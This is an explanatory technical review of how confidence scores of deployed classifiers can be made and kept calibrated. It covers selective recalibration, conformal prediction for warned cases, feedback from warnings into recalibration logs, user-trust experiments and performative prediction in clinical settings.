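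*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) leaves the scores unchanged and trains a small second network to select the cases where they are reliable. The paper illustrates the idea with a score that is exactly right when a feature of the input is 1, but too low by a fixed amount when the feature is 0. If the feature is 1 in 75% of cases and the score is 0.20 too low in the rest, the average error is about 0.05. Accepting only the cases where the feature is 1 reduces the error to zero.

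The inputs to the selecting network are the confidence, the predicted class and several measures of how unusual the case is. Its training loss is high when it accepts pairs of cases whose scores are similar and both far from the actual outcomes. This loss is above zero even for calibrated scores, since a calibrated score of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25 and one of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. Training may therefore favour confident cases to some extent, as well as calibrated ones.

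Fisch and colleagues trained the selecting network on artificially altered images and tested it on images corrupted in other ways. For lung scans, they used 6,282 from a national screening trial for training and 1,337 from another hospital for testing. Calibration error among the accepted cases, averaged over different acceptance rates, was 18% to 25% lower than with standard methods such as accepting the most confident predictions. On the lung scans, accepting by confidence mostly kept low-risk patients and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer. The selecting network did this less.

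These improvements are empirical. Fisch and colleagues prove that some selection rule exists that does not increase the calibration error, but they do not prove that training will find it. They can, however, guarantee roughly what share of cases the system accepts. With 1,000 unlabelled cases to set the threshold, the probability that the true share is more than 5 percentage points below the target is at most 0.7%.

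In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train the selection and the correction together. A single temperature can fit the accepted cases better if the system rejects cases that need a different correction. The loss is the log loss for whether the network's answer is right, averaged over the accepted cases, plus a penalty when the share of accepted cases differs from the target.

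Zollo and colleagues report that combining selection with recalibration gave consistently lower calibration error than either alone, on both medical images and general image classification. Much of the reduction came from recalibration, which Fisch and colleagues' method doesn't do after the initial temperature scaling. Again, the guarantee covers only the share of cases accepted. The method can also reduce accuracy. For example, it might reject answers scored 0.70 that are right 99% of the time and keep others with the same score that are right 70% of the time, because only the second group is calibrated.

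Neither selection method makes the scores of rejected cases reliable. In the example with the extra feature, the error among rejected cases is 0.20, four times the original average. A warning system could still use such a method to identify scores it should not display. Fisch and colleagues suggest that the system may give its answer in these cases but withhold its confidence or flag it as unreliable.

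**Selection-conditional conformal prediction.** Ordinary conformal prediction outputs a set of classes for each case, and these sets contain the true class at the chosen rate only on average over all cases. If the system warns on 5% of cases, an overall rate of 90% could mean 92% for cases without a warning and 52% for cases with one. When the trigger is a fixed rule applied to each case separately, the developer can obtain a guarantee for the warned cases by calibrating only on held-out cases that set off the same trigger.

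1. For each of the n held-out warned cases, calculate how poorly the true class fits the network's output, for instance as one minus its probability.
2. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new warned case, output every class whose number is no larger than this limit.

The new case is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking, apart from ties, so the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. The method needs at least 9 held-out warned cases for a rate of 90% and 99 for a rate of 99%. But with so few cases, a particular hospital's rate can be well above or below the target. With 250 cases, the standard deviation of that rate is about 2 percentage points.

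The calculation changes if whether a scan triggers a warning depends on the other scans, for example if the warning goes to the 5% of the day's scans with the lowest confidence. The developer then has to compare the new scan only with held-out scans that would have received a warning if they had replaced it among that day's scans.

The guarantee covers the warned cases as a whole and does not hold separately at each score. A set that contains both "harmless mole" and "melanoma" may give a doctor a clear reason to look again, but it does not show how likely melanoma is. A hospital that needs this probability still has to recalibrate the scores on warned cases.

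## How warnings change the data used for recalibration

Developers who refit a classifier's confidence correction after launch usually take the new labels from the running system. By then, the system's warnings have influenced which cases users submit and which answers they check. How much this matters depends on what the score predicts.

Suppose a network calls a mole in a photograph "harmless" with a confidence of 0.90. If the score is the probability that this answer is right, a warning cannot change whether it is right, because the mole is already either malignant or harmless. Warnings can then spoil recalibration only by changing the inputs that users submit or the labels that reach the log. But if the score predicts whether the doctor's final decision will be right, or whether the patient will be well in a year, a warning can change the outcome.

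When warnings change the inputs, the system causes a distribution shift. For instance, warnings about blurred pictures may teach users to hold the camera still. In the earlier example, where sharp and blurred pictures both get a score of 0.90, reducing the proportion of blurred pictures from 25% to 10% would raise accuracy from 90% to 93%, making the score too low.

Inputs can also change when a system makes repeated predictions about the same patient. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that in tests on stored records, nobody acts on the alerts. A live alert may lead to treatment, which changes the patient's later measurements and therefore the later alerts.

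### Errors that nobody records

Missing labels can do more damage than changed inputs. In a hypothetical set of 900 answers that all have a score of 0.90 and get no warning, 90 are wrong, so the score is calibrated.

1. Users accept most of these answers without checking them.
2. They notice and correct 30 of the 90 errors.
3. The log stores the corrected answers as wrong and the other 870 as right, which gives an accuracy of 96.7%.
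4. The developer refits the temperature on the log. If the gap between the network's two logits is 4.4 for these answers, the right temperature is 2.0, but the log gives 1.3.
5. The score rises to 0.967, although accuracy is still 90%.

The network is overconfident again. Testing the new temperature on a held-out part of the log would not show this, because the same share of errors is missing there.

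The new temperature also removes warnings from answers with a logit gap of 3, because it raises their score from 0.82 to 0.91, above the warning threshold of 0.85. Errors in these answers now reach the log only if users notice them. Higher scores may also make users check less. If they notice only 18 of the 90 errors next time, the following refit will raise the score to 0.98.

Lakkaraju and colleagues described the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions as an example. A court can observe whether a defendant returns only if the judge grants release, so the recorded outcomes are not a random sample. A similar problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If only some patients receive the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy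 can be wrong.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist but stay hidden and labels that come into existence only through the decision. For example, a biopsy can still reveal the diagnosis of an unchecked mole, but nobody can find out whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

Retraining on selective labels can produce a badly wrong model even if the population never changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example, described here in terms of loans. There are two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. The lender accepts only one kind, which makes up 10% of applicants. The lender's simple model can raise the predicted probability of repayment for one kind only by lowering it for the other. With labels for everyone, the best such model gives both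 kinds a probability of 0.5. When only accepted applicants have labels, retraining raises their probability as far as the model allows, which lowers the probability for the other 90% as far as it allows.

*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a hospital model that predicts death within 60 days. The developers first ran it without showing its predictions to clinicians. After it went live, they collected outcomes only for patients who scored above its high-risk threshold. These data are enough to measure how often high-risk predictions were right, but not to check whether scores below the threshold were calibrated.

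### How users' checking changes with the scores

The share of errors that users notice can vary, so a developer cannot measure it just once. In an experiment reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 participants decided which of three American cities a photograph showed. They answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

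In a second experiment, another 126 people also read before ten practice tasks whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they learned during practice which answers were right. The table covers the 30 tasks that followed, except for the third column, which comes from a survey after the practice tasks.

| AI's average confidence | Help | Participants who recognized the miscalibration | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
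|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

The adoption rate ranged from 40% to 70%, although the AI was equally accurate in every group. A log that counted rejected advice as an error would therefore show very different error rates for equally accurate systems. Most participants noticed the overconfidence only with help, and then they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Such a log would miss wrong advice that people followed and count correct advice that they rejected as an error, so its error rate could be too low or too high.

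Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how people's reliance on AI changes over time. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned whether they had judged correctly. One group saw ordinary answers throughout. Another saw ten ordinary answers, then five that were wrong despite a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 ordinary ones.

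Participants in the first group bet 7 cents on average and made correct judgments 89% of the time, while those in the second bet 5 cents and were correct 78% of the time. Five right answers with very low confidence had a smaller effect on bets. A single confidently wrong answer lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance. After nine such answers, participants' judgments later improved, but their bets stayed below those of people who had seen none. Bad confidence scores on mathematics questions also reduced bets on trivia questions, and vice versa, so a fault in one kind of input can change how much users check the others.

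The ordinary answers that Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated were not calibrated in the usual sense. The system was right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of only about 57%. Every answer with a confidence above 0.55 was right and every answer below 0.45 was wrong, which gives an ECE of about 0.27. Participants therefore lost trust because the system broke a pattern they had learned. A recalibration that changes what a score of 0.90 means could also damage trust, even if it makes the scores more accurate. However, the sessions lasted under seven minutes on average and both studies used paid online participants, so the effects may differ in size in a hospital.

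### Scores that change the outcome they predict

A different problem arises when people can still influence the outcome that the score predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences its own target. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In this framework, the distribution of data depends on which model people act on. A model is stable if refitting it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. A stable model's predictions are calibrated to the outcomes that follow from using it rather than to those recorded before launch.

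They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.70 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. A forecast of 0.50 then produces heads 70% of the time. Refitting gives a forecast of 0.70, which raises the frequency of heads to 74%. Further refits settle at 0.75, where the forecast matches the frequency.

A forecast of 0.83 has a lower expected Brier score (0.183) than the calibrated forecast of 0.75 (0.188), even though it produces heads only 77% of the time. Forecasting the true probability normally gives the lowest expected Brier score, but here a forecast can also lower the score by making the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish such steering from learning in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods for finding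 a stable model end at the one with the highest loss, so stability alone is weak evidence that a model is good.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if the loss meets certain curvature conditions and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. A warning threshold can violate the second condition. Suppose a system warns when a patient's predicted risk of a complication is above 20%. Some patients have a 40% risk, and a warning leads to treatment that lowers it to 10%.

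1. The model predicts 0.40, the doctor gets a warning, and 10% of these patients have the complication.
2. A refit on these outcomes lowers the prediction to 0.10, so the warnings stop.
3. Without treatment, 40% have the complication, and the next refit restores the prediction of 0.40.

No prediction is stable here. The original 0.40 correctly estimated the risk without a warning, but refitting it on treated patients replaced it with an estimate of the risk with treatment.

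The opposite case, a self-fulfilling prediction, can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that decides to give palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and groups of equal size.

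| Tumour | Predicted six-month survival | Survival before launch, all treated | Survival after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, still treated | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing, no longer treated | 0.50 | 50% | 30% |

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better after launch, with its AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.65, because its use has made the two groups more different. The only warning sign in its performance is worse calibration, with a predicted probability of 0.50 and an observed rate of 30%. If the developer recalibrates the score to 0.30, that sign disappears and the harmful policy continues.

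Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if the same model is calibrated both on past data and after launch, then for each kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. In the complication example, the gap between 0.40 and 10% is a sign that the warnings work.

The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes/no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. With more features, benefits to some patients and harm to others with the same score could cancel out. The theorem also does not apply to a score for whether the network has read a fixed scan correctly. A warning does not change whether the reading is correct, so the score should stay calibrated after launch.

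### Measurements from systems in use

No published study seems to have measured one system's calibration before and after its warnings went live, although the clinical literature is large enough that one may exist. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* comes close. It reports a calibration analysis at one of three hospitals where models were triggering live alerts, but does not quantify their effect on patients' outcomes.

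*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reported a modest fall in AUROC compared with the original model. The fall cannot be attributed to the alerts because the patients in the two periods also differed, and AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration. It is therefore unknown how strongly the feedback described above affects real warning systems.

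### Labelling a random sample

The simplest protection is to label a random sample of answers, whether or not they triggered a warning. If experts check 300 of the 900 unwarned answers, they will find about 30 errors, and the measured accuracy will have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 96.7%. When the developer combines these labels with those of warned cases, each checked unwarned answer has to count three times because it represents three unwarned answers.

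This method assumes that the experts are right and that each answer's chance of selection is known. It is safer if the experts don't see the network's answer first, since they may otherwise accept it too readily. The drawback is that experts spend most of their time on answers that turn out to be right.

Random audits are also useful if software does the labelling. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses automated judges that grade the output of clinical AI, such as notes from a medical scribe program. Clinicians might find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. The paper proposes tracking disagreements between clinicians and the judge on a cumulative chart, which adds up departures from the expected rate until the total crosses a limit. A developer could track errors among unwarned answers the same way to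 decide when to refit.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

If experts are too expensive, the developer can try to correct the users' own labels. Suppose 300 of the 900 answers are difficult and contain 60 errors, while the other 600 are easy and contain 30. Users check 45% of the difficult answers and 10% of the easy ones, and they find every error in the answers they check. They find 27 errors among 135 difficult answers and 3 among 60 easy ones, for the same total of 30 as before.

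| Treatment of the unchecked answers | Errors | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | 30 | 900 | 96.7% |
| Left out | 30 | 195 | 84.6% |
| Left out, with each checked answer weighted by 1/(chance of a check) | 90 | 900 | 90.0% |

Leaving out the unchecked answers makes the network look worse than it is, because users mostly check difficult answers. Weighting corrects this by counting each checked difficult answer 2.2 times and each checked easy answer 10 times.

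The correction depends on two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states for selective labels in general. First, among answers with the same recorded features, those that users check must be as accurate as those they don't. This assumption fails if a doctor checks a scan because the patient looks ill and the log contains only the scan. Second, every kind of answer must have a chance of being checked that is clearly above zero.

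Systems whose scores decide which labels they receive tend to violate the second assumption. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) notes that randomizing selection only among cases above a cutoff doesn't help, since the others still have no chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail with selective labels, even if the data include every relevant feature. For instance, if experts always make the same decision about some kind of case, there may be no labels to weight.

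The chance that someone checks a prediction also has to be estimated again after every recalibration. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a ten-point change in average confidence altered reliance considerably.

Many logs record corrections but not checks, so an accepted answer may be right or may just not have been checked. To estimate accuracy from such a log, the developer has to know how likely users are to notice an error. For example, if users notice one third of errors and correct 30 out of 900 answers, the true accuracy is 90%, but a developer who assumes they notice half would estimate 93.3%. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for such data, in which only some of the positive cases (here, the errors) are labeled.

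A developer who cannot estimate these chances may still be able to set limits on them. If between 0% and 20% of the 705 unchecked answers are wrong, the overall accuracy is between 81% and 96.7%. Valdrighi and colleagues train on the true labels where they exist and on the worst case within such limits for the unlabelled cases. In a simulated lending task, the results were close to those of retraining with every label. But the limits come from outside the log, and wide limits would produce very cautious scores.

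### Withholding some warnings

For scores that predict an outcome, auditing is not enough, because no expert can observe what would have happened to a warned patient without the warning. The developer can learn this by withholding a random share of warnings. In the complication example, 40% of the patients whose warnings were withheld would have the complication, which confirms the original score and shows that a warning lowers the risk by 30 percentage points.

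If the hospital withheld 100 warnings, about 30 more patients would have the complication. The hospital could justify this only while the benefit of the warnings was in serious doubt. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and then compares the outcomes of their patients. This assumes that the two groups of caregivers see similar patients and that the warnings do not affect the group without access.

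When the score predicts whether the network's answer is right, withholding warnings is the wrong remedy. Users check fewer answers without them, so the log would contain even fewer of the network's errors.

### Online recalibration

Online recalibration updates the correction after every new label instead of refitting it periodically. For temperature scaling, a simple version changes 1/T by a small step to lower the log loss on the latest answer. With two classes, a right answer raises 1/T in proportion to the logit gap times (1 − confidence), and a wrong answer lowers it in proportion to the gap times the confidence. At a confidence of 0.90, one wrong answer cancels the effect of nine right ones, so the temperature stays about the same if accuracy is 90%.

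Kuleshov and Ermon proposed online recalibration methods in 2017, and Gupta and Ramdas developed an online form of Platt scaling in 2023. The guarantees for both hold even if the data do not come from a fixed distribution, which makes these methods attractive for a system that changes its own inputs. But both assume that the true label arrives after every prediction.

This assumption fails when the log is incomplete. If the log has 29 apparently correct answers for each recorded error, the simple version above would drift to a temperature of 1.3, the same as the ordinary refit, without anyone deciding to refit. Updating only on randomly audited answers avoids the bias, but the correction can then adapt only as fast as the audits supply labels.

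For performative outcomes, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online method reaches stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the radiotherapy example, the recalibrated score of 0.30 is also stable, even though the hospital is still withholding treatment from the patients who need it.
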